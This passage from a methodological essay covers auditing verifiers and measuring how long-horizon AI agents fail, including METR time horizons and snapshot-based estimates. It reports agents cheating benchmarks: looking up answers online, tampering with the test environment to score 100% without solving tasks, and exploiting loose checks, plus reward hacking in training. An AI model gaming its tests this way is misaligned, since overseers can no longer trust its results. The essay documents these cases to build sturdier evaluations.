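| MCP-Atlas | 500 | On 72 tasks, the model judge changes its verdict on an identical answer; on 47, it rejects a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a defective result |

The DeepSWE result and the 1.4% disagreement that Huang and colleagues reported for hand-written verifiers measure different things, so they need not conflict. A verifier that wrongly accepts a solution with one missing block can still judge nearly all actual runs correctly, because agents may rarely produce a solution that is otherwise perfect. This flaw matters more as agents improve, because more of their failures will be nearly complete solutions.

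Many false passes occur because a check tests only a superficial feature of the result. One task in Agents' Last Exam asks the agent to process customer transactions, but its verifier compares only five totals. Zhang and colleagues assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer" and got full marks. Another verifier searches a statistical script for five text patterns, and one line of code that never runs can match all five. This verifier accepted results in which random numbers had replaced patients' survival times.

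*OSWORLD 2.0* describes a similar risk with a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A verifier that checks only the places along the route would also accept driving directions. In the shop's migration, a check that only counts customers and looks for empty name fields would accept a table that names every customer Anne Smith.

### Shortcuts and attacks on the scorer

A verifier that only compares an agent's final answer with the correct one can't detect whether the agent got it from a source it should not have used. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to help search the logs from four of those benchmarks. They found agents that looked up the benchmark and its answers on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task. They also found that one agent's harness had been leaking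 test data to it, and they discarded that agent's results.

An agent can also interfere with the scoring program. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent could change, then relied on the output. Running the tests in a copy of that environment doesn't help if the copy includes testing software the agent has altered. The tester should move only the agent's work into a clean environment with fresh copies of the tests.

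The program that reads the test output needs checking too. *VerifierBench* (2026) removed 35 Terminal-Bench tasks from its collection because this program counted skipped tests as passes. An agent could then raise its score by skipping difficult tests.

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of counting them gave 71 hours. A successful cheat doesn't show whether the model could have done the work without cheating. For a completion rate, testers should count cheating as failure, because the assigned work was not done, and publish the number of such runs separately.

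### Visible checkpoints and training

An agent that can read its checkpoints receives part of the plan. The four checkpoints of the shop's migration show which layers need changing, suggest an order, and remind an agent to update the client if it would otherwise have forgotten. Peng and colleagues warn that checkpoints can also reveal where to find the problem, or even the reference solution. They recommend testing agents both with the stages and with only the goal. If an agent completes 60% of migrations with the list of stages and 35% without it, the list raises its completion rate by 25 percentage points. The 60% rate is weak evidence of how the agent would perform for a customer who supplies only the goal.

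If the instruction hid everything, the checks could fail an agent for missing requirements it was never given, a fault OpenAI found in both coding benchmarks. The instruction can avoid this by stating every requirement that the agent cannot reasonably infer, without listing the stages or the tests.

The problem gets worse when developers use the checks as rewards in training. If an agent happens to find a loophole in 1% of its runs, the test results barely change, but training reinforces whatever was rewarded, so the agent may learn to use the loophole in most runs. Rewarding checkpoints separately can also teach an agent to collect easy credit, such as the quarter of the points it gets under the poor schema check for adding two empty columns. The checks' error rate may therefore be far higher after training than before.

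Developers can guard against this by keeping some tasks and checks out of training. If scores rise on the training checks but not on the hidden ones, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the checks instead of doing the work. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when improving Veritas, their system for writing verifiers. They kept a change only if it also helped on separate validation tasks, which happened in only four of 32 rounds.

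### How to audit a verifier

A tester can find many of these faults before running an expensive experiment:

1. **Grade the reference solution several times.** It should get full marks every time. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference solutions of 22 out of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks failed in their environment, and another 10 produced no verdict. They blamed their own set-up and excluded these tasks, which was sensible, because an agent's failure there would have meant nothing.
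2. **Grade an agent that does nothing.** It should get no credit. If some checks already pass in the starting state, such as a check that no customer has disappeared, the tester should use them only as gates.
3. **Grade deliberately broken solutions.** The tester can remove one step from the reference solution or change one value, for example by swapping a single customer's two names. The tester can also delete each check in turn and confirm that at least one broken solution then gets through. If none does, either the check is redundant or the broken solutions don't test it.
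4. **Grade correct solutions that differ from the reference.** For the shop, one could use another database library and another could add a harmless query. Both should pass.
5. **Have people solve the task from the instruction alone.** The two people who tried each *OSWORLD 2.0* task also checked whether its checkpoints measured real progress. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro formed their own opinion of each task before they saw what the automatic filter had found.
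6. **Read the logs of actual runs.** Runs that fail a single check may reveal false rejections, while surprisingly short successful runs may reveal shortcuts. The tester should also read a random sample, since unusual scores do not expose every fault.

When a test accepts a deliberately damaged solution, people must still judge whether the test is at fault, because the solution may be correct. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 solutions that Zhang and colleagues had cut short or altered. Of these, 34 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed only a message or a redundant check. The other 10 exposed faults in the tests.

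A check should also be tested on solutions from a person or model that did not write it. In one example from *VerifierBench*, an AI agent wrote a verifier that wrongly prohibited a harmless database query. The agent's own test solution did not include the query, so the test could not reveal the mistake. Verifiers written by AI agents often reject correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers produced by Veritas rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, counting missing verdicts as rejections.

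*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for writing software with mathematical proofs of correctness, lets agents challenge a task. An agent can submit a proof that no program could meet the requirements or that the reference solution violates them. A computer checks the proof, so the agent can't escape a hard task just by claiming it is impossible. Most tasks don't allow such proofs, but testers can still let agents report suspected faults for a person to investigate.

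An audit that finds no errors still leaves some uncertainty about a verifier's error rate. If a verifier accepts 30 out of 30 independent correct solutions, it could still wrongly reject almost 10% of correct solutions, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 solutions, all accepted. Few testers can collect that many for one task, but testers can pool solutions across tasks to estimate the average rate for the benchmark. They should also save the final state of every run, so that if they find a faulty check, they can correct it and regrade all agents without repeating the runs.

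## How long must tasks be to reveal failure?

A test should include tasks short enough that the agent completes nearly all of them, tasks long enough that it completes almost none, and several lengths in between. The length at which performance collapses varies too much between agents and domains for a fixed number of stages to work. A tester has to find suitable lengths with a small pilot, then do most of the runs at lengths where the completion rate is falling.

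### A pilot at doubling lengths

Suppose a tester extends each of 20 base tasks to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 stages, and runs an agent once on every version. These invented results are typical of an agent that has the same chance of passing every stage:

| Length | Completed in the pilot | Predicted if p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 stages | 18 of 20 | 89% |
| 8 stages | 16 of 20 | 78% |
| 16 stages | 12 of 20 | 61% |
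| 32 stages | 8 of 20 | 38% |
| 64 stages | 3 of 20 | 14% |
| 128 stages | 0 of 20 | 2% |

Each doubling of the number of stages roughly squares the completion rate, as it should if p is constant. A value of p = 0.97 fits all 120 runs best, and the compounding formula then predicts that completion falls to 50% at 23 stages, 10% at 76 and 1% at 152.

Even if the runs are independent, the pilot results are consistent with any p between about 0.961 and 0.979, so the 50% length could be anywhere from 18 to 32 stages. This estimate is accurate enough for choosing the lengths of the main test, but not for publishing a threshold.

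If completion drops from 80% to zero when task length doubles, the tester should add lengths between the two, because the agent may fail abruptly beyond a certain length. If completion falls more slowly than the formula predicts, the tasks probably differ in difficulty, and the tester should look at the results for each base task. If the agent fails most of the shortest tasks, the tester should add even shorter ones or fix the tasks.

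Doubling works less well if the tester measures task length by how long a human takes. Tasks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes all fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no change in difficulty, so all four would be about equally hard. They replaced METR's assumption of a steady rise in difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out data. They recommend checking plots of the individual tasks before trusting a time horizon.

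### Levels below, within and beyond the threshold

With the pilot's estimate, the tester could plan the main test like this:

| Length | Predicted completion | Runs | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stages | 89% | 20 | Below the threshold |
| 10 stages | 74% | 40 | Within |
| 23 stages | 50% | 60 | Within |
| 45 stages | 25% | 60 | Within |
| 76 stages | 10% | 40 | Within |
| 152 stages | 1% | 20 | Beyond |

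The four-stage tasks are a control. If a new agent completes only half of them, something other than length is wrong. The agent may be unable to use one of the tools, or the environment may not be starting properly. Without the control, the tester could wrongly blame length for the agent's failures on long tasks.

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, success clearly fell with task length, but the curve is hard to interpret because the agents also failed more than three quarters of the shortest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any longer task.

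For short tasks, the time a person needs was a poor guide to how hard the task was for agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. In one booking task, a pop-up window that a person would close without thinking kept moving while the agent decided where to click. The agent was working from a screenshot, so it clicked where the button had been. A task that people finish quickly is therefore a suitable control only if agents have been shown to complete it.

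The 152-stage tasks are worth running even though the agent will probably fail them all. If it completes 5 out of 20 when the formula predicts 1%, some of the tasks may be much easier than others, the agent may have found a shortcut, or the verifier may be accepting bad work. The tasks will also be ready for better agents, and until then partial scores may show differences between agents that complete none of them.

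Once every agent scores zero at one level, longer levels add nothing to a comparison of completion rates. Wang and colleagues saw the start of this effect when the gaps between their models narrowed beyond the breaking region. False passes also limit how long tasks can usefully be, because they can outnumber real successes at such lengths. Testing one level beyond the threshold is usually enough.

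Most runs should fall within the threshold. If p is constant, a run is most informative about p at the length where the agent completes about 20% of tasks, which is 52 stages in this example. A run of 23 stages provides about three quarters as much information, and a run of 4 stages provides less than a fifth.

Costs change this calculation. If a run's cost is proportional to its number of stages, a dollar spent on four-stage tasks yields more than twice as much information about p as a dollar spent on 52-stage tasks. But this is true only if p stays the same in longer tasks, which is what the long tasks are meant to test.

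### How many tasks and how many runs

An agent that fails a task 20 times in a row may still be able to do it. An agent with a true completion rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the tester can rule out only rates above 14% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

Small samples can also make performance appear to drop suddenly when it hasn't. At 76 stages, an agent with a constant p of 0.97 has a 12% chance of completing none of 20 independent runs. At 64 stages the chance is less than 5%, so zero completions there would be reasonable evidence that performance has fallen faster than the formula predicts. When the completion rate is about 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 independent runs and about 10 points with 100.

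These figures assume that every run uses a different task. Repeated runs on one task provide less information about tasks in general, because an agent often gets the same result each time. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

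Suppose a tester can afford 60 runs on tasks like these, and the agent succeeds half the time on those with varying results. The margin of error then depends heavily on how the tester divides the runs:

| Division of the 60 runs | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one run each | ±13 percentage points |
| 10 tasks, six runs each | ±26 percentage points |
| 3 tasks, 20 runs each | ±47 percentage points |

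Six runs on each of ten tasks give only about as much information as 14 runs on separate tasks. Repeated runs still show which tasks the agent completes reliably and which it completes by luck. They also take much less work than new tasks, which someone has to write and audit. A sensible compromise is two or three runs on each of as many tasks as the tester can build.

The error bars on a published curve may cover only one of these two sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues ran the same tasks three times at each level and plotted the standard deviation. Their bars therefore show how much the score changes when the agent repeats the same tasks, but not how much it would change with another set of tasks, which could be considerably more. Using the same base tasks at every length helps the tester compare lengths, because an unusually hard base task lowers the results at all of them.

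### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR applies the same idea to tasks measured by how long they take a human expert. Its *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Both describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

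For most tasks, METR estimates how long a human would take by paying skilled people to do the task as quickly as possible, then taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) These people don't know the project beforehand, so an experienced employee would probably need less time. But leaving out the failed attempts may make the estimate too low for hard tasks, if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

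METR then gives the agent six runs on each task, about 1,000 in total. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the results. In terms of human time t and the 50% horizon h, the predicted success rate is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). The two horizons given earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet correspond to a β of about 1. An agent with this slope would complete 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon and 10% of tasks nine times as long.

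METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and makes human completion times hard to measure reliably. A few broken tasks would also have a large effect on the result. If 1% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 99% of the time.

### The end of METR's task set

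To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but with an interval that wide, the apparent acceleration could have been due to chance.

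In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of its next leading model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

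The logistic curve shows why the intervals are so wide. With a β of 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 43% of 16-hour tasks, so METR would observe almost none of the lower half of its curve. METR would need 48-hour tasks to observe a 20% success rate. Running the five longest tasks more often would not help much. If agents' results on them varied as much as GPT-5's did on two-hour tasks, even six runs of each would leave a margin of error of about 37 percentage points.

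METR can't create long tasks by joining short ones together. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

By September 2026, METR was also relying on small sets of difficult tasks. METR (2026) used five to assess Claude Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research, with ten business days of access to the model. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Five tasks can show in detail what an agent achieves, but they are too few to fit a reliable curve.

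METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Extending a set of automatically checked tasks may therefore restore the missing part of the curve without showing how agents handle work that depends on judgement.

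### How long a set of tasks stays useful

Testers can estimate in advance when agents will outgrow their tasks. If the longest tasks are m times an agent's present 50% horizon, and the horizon doubles every d months, the best agents will complete half of the longest tasks after

d × log₂(m) months.

The horizon must double three times to reach tasks eight times its present length, which would take a year if it doubles every four months. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives METR's estimated doubling time as 129 days for models since 2023 and 188 days for the whole period. The horizon would reach those tasks in just under 13 months if the first trend continues, and in more than 18 months if the second does.

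Even this overstates how long the tasks remain useful for measuring a horizon, as METR's experience shows. If β is 1 and the tester wants some tasks that the agent completes only 20% of the time, the longest tasks must stay at least four times as long as the horizon. Tasks that start at eight times the horizon meet this requirement for only one doubling of the horizon, or four months. To meet it for a year, they would have to start at 32 times the horizon.

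Building the tasks also takes up part of this time. If a team needs six months to build them and wants another year before agents complete half of the longest ones, it must plan for 4.5 doublings of the horizon. The longest tasks should then be about 23 times as long as the horizon when construction begins.

The trend in METR's data may not apply to other kinds of work, so testers should check it against results from their own field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take them four to eight hours.

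These figures imply a similar pace to METR's. With a β of 1, the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) are proportional to the horizon. The odds rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones, which would mean the horizon doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months. This calculation is rough because OpenAI estimated the success rates itself and the mix of tasks may have changed. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs models.

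The agent with a 50% length of 23 stages would complete only 0.4% of tasks eight times as long, or 184 stages. The tester should build these tasks early but run only a small sample until agents improve, since nearly all runs would fail now.

### The agent's limit and the budget's

An agent may fail a long task because it runs out of time, tokens or permitted steps. If tasks of every length have the same budget, the completion rate will drop sharply at the length where the budget runs out, even if the agent could have finished with more. The budget should therefore grow with the length of the task. A tester could measure how much successful runs use per stage on short tasks and allow three times that amount per stage at every length.

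*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* attributes 518 of 660 unresolved runs, or 79%, to its 90-minute time limit. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself, and in 3% the harness failed. The total of 660 is puzzling, because 17 models attempting 46 tasks made 782 runs and only 50 passed, which leaves 732 unresolved. Even if none of the 72 missing runs reached the time limit, the limit would still account for 71% of unresolved runs.

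A run that hits the time limit would not necessarily succeed with more time. The average partial score of the timed-out runs was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so most were probably far from finished. Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task despite the stated limit of 90, and it solved only one task. Still, the agents in the timed-out runs were working when they hit the limit, and some might have finished if allowed to continue.

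Runs that end early have a different cause and need a different remedy. In 14 of them, the agent stopped with a partial score of at least 0.75, apparently treating the task as finished. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They may all have failed to check their work carefully, but such similar results could also mean that the task's instructions or verifier are faulty. Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 when it stopped early, so it gave up with most of the work undone.

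*OSWORLD 2.0* compared limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks at all three limits. It averaged 95 steps under the 500-step limit, so for most tasks the limit evidently made no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when it made one tool call per step, so a limit of 150 would have cut short many of its runs.

The same number of steps can also allow very different amounts of work. When Claude Opus 4.8 could make several tool calls in one step, it averaged 482 calls in 103 steps. When it could make only one call per step, it averaged about 190 calls in about 190 steps. A step limit therefore favors a harness that combines actions, just as a time limit favors a fast model.

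The most efficient way to study the effect of a time limit is to run each agent once with a generous limit and record when it first reaches a correct final result and when it stops. The tester can then calculate the completion rate under any shorter limit without more runs. If completion at 76 stages is 10% after one hour, 25% after two and 26% after four, a one-hour limit would cut off many runs that could have succeeded, while results with a limit of two hours or more would mostly reflect the agent's ability. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent that knows it has one hour may work differently.

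For every failed run, the tester should record whether the agent stopped on its own, reached a limit or was interrupted by a fault in the harness or environment. Runs that reached a limit count as failures under that limit. Runs that a fault interrupted are not evidence about the agent, so the tester should repeat them. METR restarts runs after such faults and checks whether each model had enough tokens.

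METR has also experimented with a budget-based measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value below that amount, and the person does above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimated horizons from zero to $3,300 for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each run could cost up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%, although METR considers that figure very uncertain. A larger budget would probably not have helped the weaker models.

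### Tasks chosen because a model failed them

Some benchmark designers adjust their tasks until a strong model fails. This makes the finished benchmark hard, but it also biases the results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each of 120 tasks, and the designers keep only those it fails three times in a row. They will keep about 41 tasks, on which the model has a recorded success rate of zero. If they run the model on those tasks again, it will complete about 30% of them, because they are no harder for it than the discarded ones.

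In practice, tasks differ, so the designers will also keep those that expose the particular weaknesses of the model they used. Another model with different weaknesses may then look better than it is. HORIZON has the opposite problem because it selected short tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed, and another model may look worse on them than it is.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute limit and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult but still solvable in principle. It kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks after quality checks. Tuning the tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro could have put that model at a disadvantage, but it still solved three, and only Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved more. The effect on the ranking may therefore be small.

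The effect on the time-outs could be larger. If the designers made tasks harder until one model struggled to finish within 90 minutes, other models would probably run out of time too. The 79% figure describes how runs end on this set of tasks and is not a reliable estimate of how often agents run out of time on long tasks in general. A benchmark built this way also cannot show the length at which agents begin to fail, because the designers chose the difficulty to produce failure.

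Testers can avoid most of this bias by fixing the lengths in advance and keeping every sound task, including those agents find easy. If they need a model to adjust the difficulty, they should use several from different developers and leave those models out of the final ranking, or at least identify them. They should also discard the runs used for selection and measure completion with new ones. METR takes a similar precaution by adjusting its harness on a small development set, then scoring the agent on separate tasks.

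### What the runs cost

The price of a test depends more on the model and the length of the tasks than on the number of runs. These are estimates from 2026 for one attempt at every task:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Cost per task | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | 46 | Hy3 | $3.62 | $170 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | 46 | Grok 4.5 | $10.95 | $500 |
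| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | 46 | GPT-5.4 | $25.77 | $1,190 |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | 108 | MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | $260 |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | 108 | Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per step | $72.40 | $7,800 |

Deng and colleagues report that a full evaluation on SWE-Milestone costs about $500 with Claude Opus 4.5. Spending more does not guarantee a better result. GPT-5.4 was the most expensive model on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* but solved only one task, while Grok 4.5 solved 13 for less than half the price.

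Repeating expensive tests quickly becomes unaffordable. METR uses six attempts per task, and doing the same for every *OSWORLD 2.0* task with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $47,000. This helps explain why many benchmarks report a single attempt per task, although one attempt can't show whether the agent would succeed again.

In the main test planned above, the 152-stage tasks account for 8% of the runs but 29% of all stages. If cost is proportional to length, halving the number of these runs would save about 14% of the budget and lose little information about the threshold. Cutting the four-stage runs would save less than 1% but remove the control.

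Measuring human time can cost more than running the agents. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for work on the speedrun, paying three people to complete one 100-hour task would cost $45,000. METR already uses expert estimates for some tasks without reliable human times. A tester who measures length in stages avoids the expense of timing people but can't say how much human work the agent's 50% length represents.

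## What is learned by starting an agent in the middle of a task?

Testers start agents from snapshots, which are saved states of an environment, to estimate completion rates that are too low to measure with full runs. They also use snapshots to check whether an agent does worse when building on its own earlier work than when building on correct work.

Peng and colleagues want testers to declare, for each snapshot, the state of the environment, how much of the earlier conversation the agent sees, what information the snapshot reveals, and the budget for the stage. A pass rate measured with an empty conversation and a generous budget may not hold for an agent that reaches the same stage after three hours of work.

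### Estimating a rare success

Suppose a task has ten stages and an agent passes each one 70% of the time. Its completion rate is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. With snapshots, a tester can run the agent on each stage 30 times, then multiply the ten pass rates to estimate the completion rate from 300 stage attempts.

A budget of 300 stage attempts is enough for 30 runs from the beginning of the task if every run works through all ten stages. If each run stops at its first failed stage, it attempts only 3.2 stages on average, and the same budget is enough for about 93 runs.

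| Method | Chance of recording no success | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attempts at each of ten stages | Practically zero | 1.1 percentage points |
| 93 full runs that stop at the first failure | 7% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 30 full runs through all ten stages | 42% | 3.0 percentage points |

Matching the precision of the snapshots would take about 226 runs from the start, or roughly 730 stage attempts if each run stops at its first failure and 2,260 if it doesn't. The advantage of snapshots grows as success becomes rarer. With a pass rate of 50% per stage, the agent completes about one run in a thousand, and 300 stage attempts would allow about 150 runs that stop at the first failure. There is an 86% chance that none of them would succeed. The same number of attempts from snapshots would still give an estimate of the success rate, with a typical error of about 60%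 of its value.

Adding checkpoints to full runs doesn't bring this gain, because multiplying the stage pass rates observed in those runs just gives the share of runs that finished. Only about four of 93 full runs would reach the tenth stage, whereas the snapshots provide 30 attempts there. Snapshots also let the tester make more attempts at the stages where they add the most precision. To estimate the product of the pass rates most precisely, a stage that the agent passes half the time needs about three times as many attempts as one that it passes 90% of the time.

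These figures don't include the work of making the snapshots. This takes little work if the tester already has a reference solution for each stage. Otherwise, someone has to complete the first nine stages correctly before an agent can start at the tenth.

### Where the bias comes from

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this *milestone method* in 2024 to estimate how likely agents were to complete tasks they rarely manage. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared it with counting successes in full runs. The milestone method reduced the variance of the estimates but introduced bias, and it underestimated the completion rate for many realistic tasks. A related method, in which an expert guides the agent by choosing among several proposed actions, underestimated the rate for every task, and more severely.

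Højmark and colleagues attribute the milestone method's bias to its constraining assumptions. The formula assumes that the agent must pass the chosen stages in the chosen order. If an agent can also finish the shop's migration by putting the names in a separate table, the formula leaves out those successes when the snapshots have two new columns instead. It also treats a failed stage as the end of the run, although in a full run the agent might notice the fault two stages later and repair it.

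A less obvious source of bias is that an agent that does well early in a run often continues to do well. Suppose the agent understands the project well in half its runs, and passes each of the ten stages with a probability of 0.9 in those runs and 0.5 in the rest. If attempts from each snapshot are also split evenly between the two kinds, the tester will measure a 70% pass rate at every stage and, by multiplying the ten rates, predict a completion rate of 2.8%. But in a full run, the agent's level of understanding stays the same from the first stage to the last, so it completes 35% of its good runs and almost none of the others, or about 17% overall.

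More attempts won't help, because they only make the estimate converge on 2.8%. In this example, even 30 full runs would do better, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points, while the snapshot estimate would be off by about 15. The full runs would also reveal the mistake, because the agent would complete about five of the 30, and five or more successes would occur less than 1% of the time if the true rate were 2.8%. A tester who relies on the milestone method should therefore always add some full runs, even if they are too few to measure the completion rate precisely.

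Measuring from a snapshot can also make an agent's chance of passing look higher than it is. A snapshot usually contains clean, correct work, but an agent that reaches the same stage by itself may have left faults that no checkpoint caught.

### When every attempt fails

If an agent fails all its attempts at a stage, the product of the stage success rates is zero, which is hardly a credible estimate of the completion rate. A developer testing for dangerous abilities often gets this result at every stage and wants to know how reassuring it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

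In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. At 97.5% confidence, these results are still compatible with a pass rate of almost 9% at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four stages in a row, and the results are enough to conclude that its chance of completing the task within 169 stage attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, it can retry each stage until it succeeds, so the same results support the 1% limit for only 10 stage attempts.

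The calculation assumes that an agent in real use never has a better chance of passing a stage than it had when started from the snapshot. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the stage tests do not check this. In their counterexample, which resembles the good and bad runs above, the agent's success at two stages depends on the same lucky circumstance. It therefore passes both stages as often as it passes one, and multiplying the two pass rates underestimates the danger.

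### The horizon residual

For diagnosis, the gap between the snapshot estimate and the full runs is itself the result. Peng and colleagues write qᵢ for the agent's chance of passing stage i from a snapshot in which the earlier stages are complete. If the task follows a fixed path and needs every stage, the predicted completion rate is

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The tester fixes the stages, snapshots and budgets beforehand, calculates this prediction, and only then measures P(observed), the completion rate in full runs. The *horizon residual* compares the two:

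Γ = ln(P(expected) / P(observed)).

Γ is zero if the prediction is right, positive if the agent does worse in full runs than predicted, and negative if it does better. Γ is a natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat.

In one example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted completion rate for the full task is therefore 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes only 10% of its full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41 nats, which means that it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A completion rate of 41% would not be evidence that the agent has special difficulty with long tasks, since its success rate on the separate repairs would explain the result.

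The residual can be split by stage if the tester also checks each stage during the full runs. Let rᵢ be the share of full runs that pass stage i among those that passed all the earlier ones. Each stage then contributes ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), and the contributions add up to Γ. Peng and colleagues suppose contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which correspond to these pass rates:

| Repair | Passed from a snapshot | Passed in full runs | Contribution |
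|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The largest loss appears at the third repair, so a tester would investigate there first. The first row is a control because no earlier work exists at that point. A real gap there must come from a difference in the set-up, such as an instruction that lists all four repairs instead of one. If that gap is large, the tester should correct the set-up before interpreting the other rows.

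The later rows rest on little data. Out of 100 full runs, about 65 would reach the second repair, 32 the third and 14 the fourth. The overall residual is more reliable, though still rough. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for its variance:

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P(observed))/(m₀P(observed)),

where mᵢ is the number of attempts at stage i and m₀ the number of full runs. With 50 attempts at each repair and 100 full runs, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 0.8 to 2.1 nats. The agent could be completing half as many runs as predicted or an eighth as many. Over 80% of the variance comes from the full runs, so extra money should go there.

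This formula assumes independent attempts. When the stage results and full runs come from the same tasks, the true uncertainty is usually larger, and the paper recommends estimating it by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. If no full run succeeds, the residual is infinite and the tester can report only a lower limit. For example, if the predicted success rate is 41%, 59 failures in a row would imply a residual of at least 2.1 nats.

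The tester should also calculate the prediction for each task separately and then average the predictions. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, a prediction from the average stage pass rate would give a residual of −1.3 nats. This would wrongly suggest that the agent did better in long runs, when every stage was exactly as hard as in the separate tests.

### What a residual leaves unexplained

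A positive residual alone isn't enough to determine its cause. The agent may have damaged the code during earlier repairs, lost track of the goal, been distracted by a long conversation, or failed to recover from a mistake. The problem may also have started in a different stage from the one with the largest contribution. For example, if the shop's storage code loses middle names and the storage checkpoint doesn't test for them, the failure may appear only when the client displays a customer's name.

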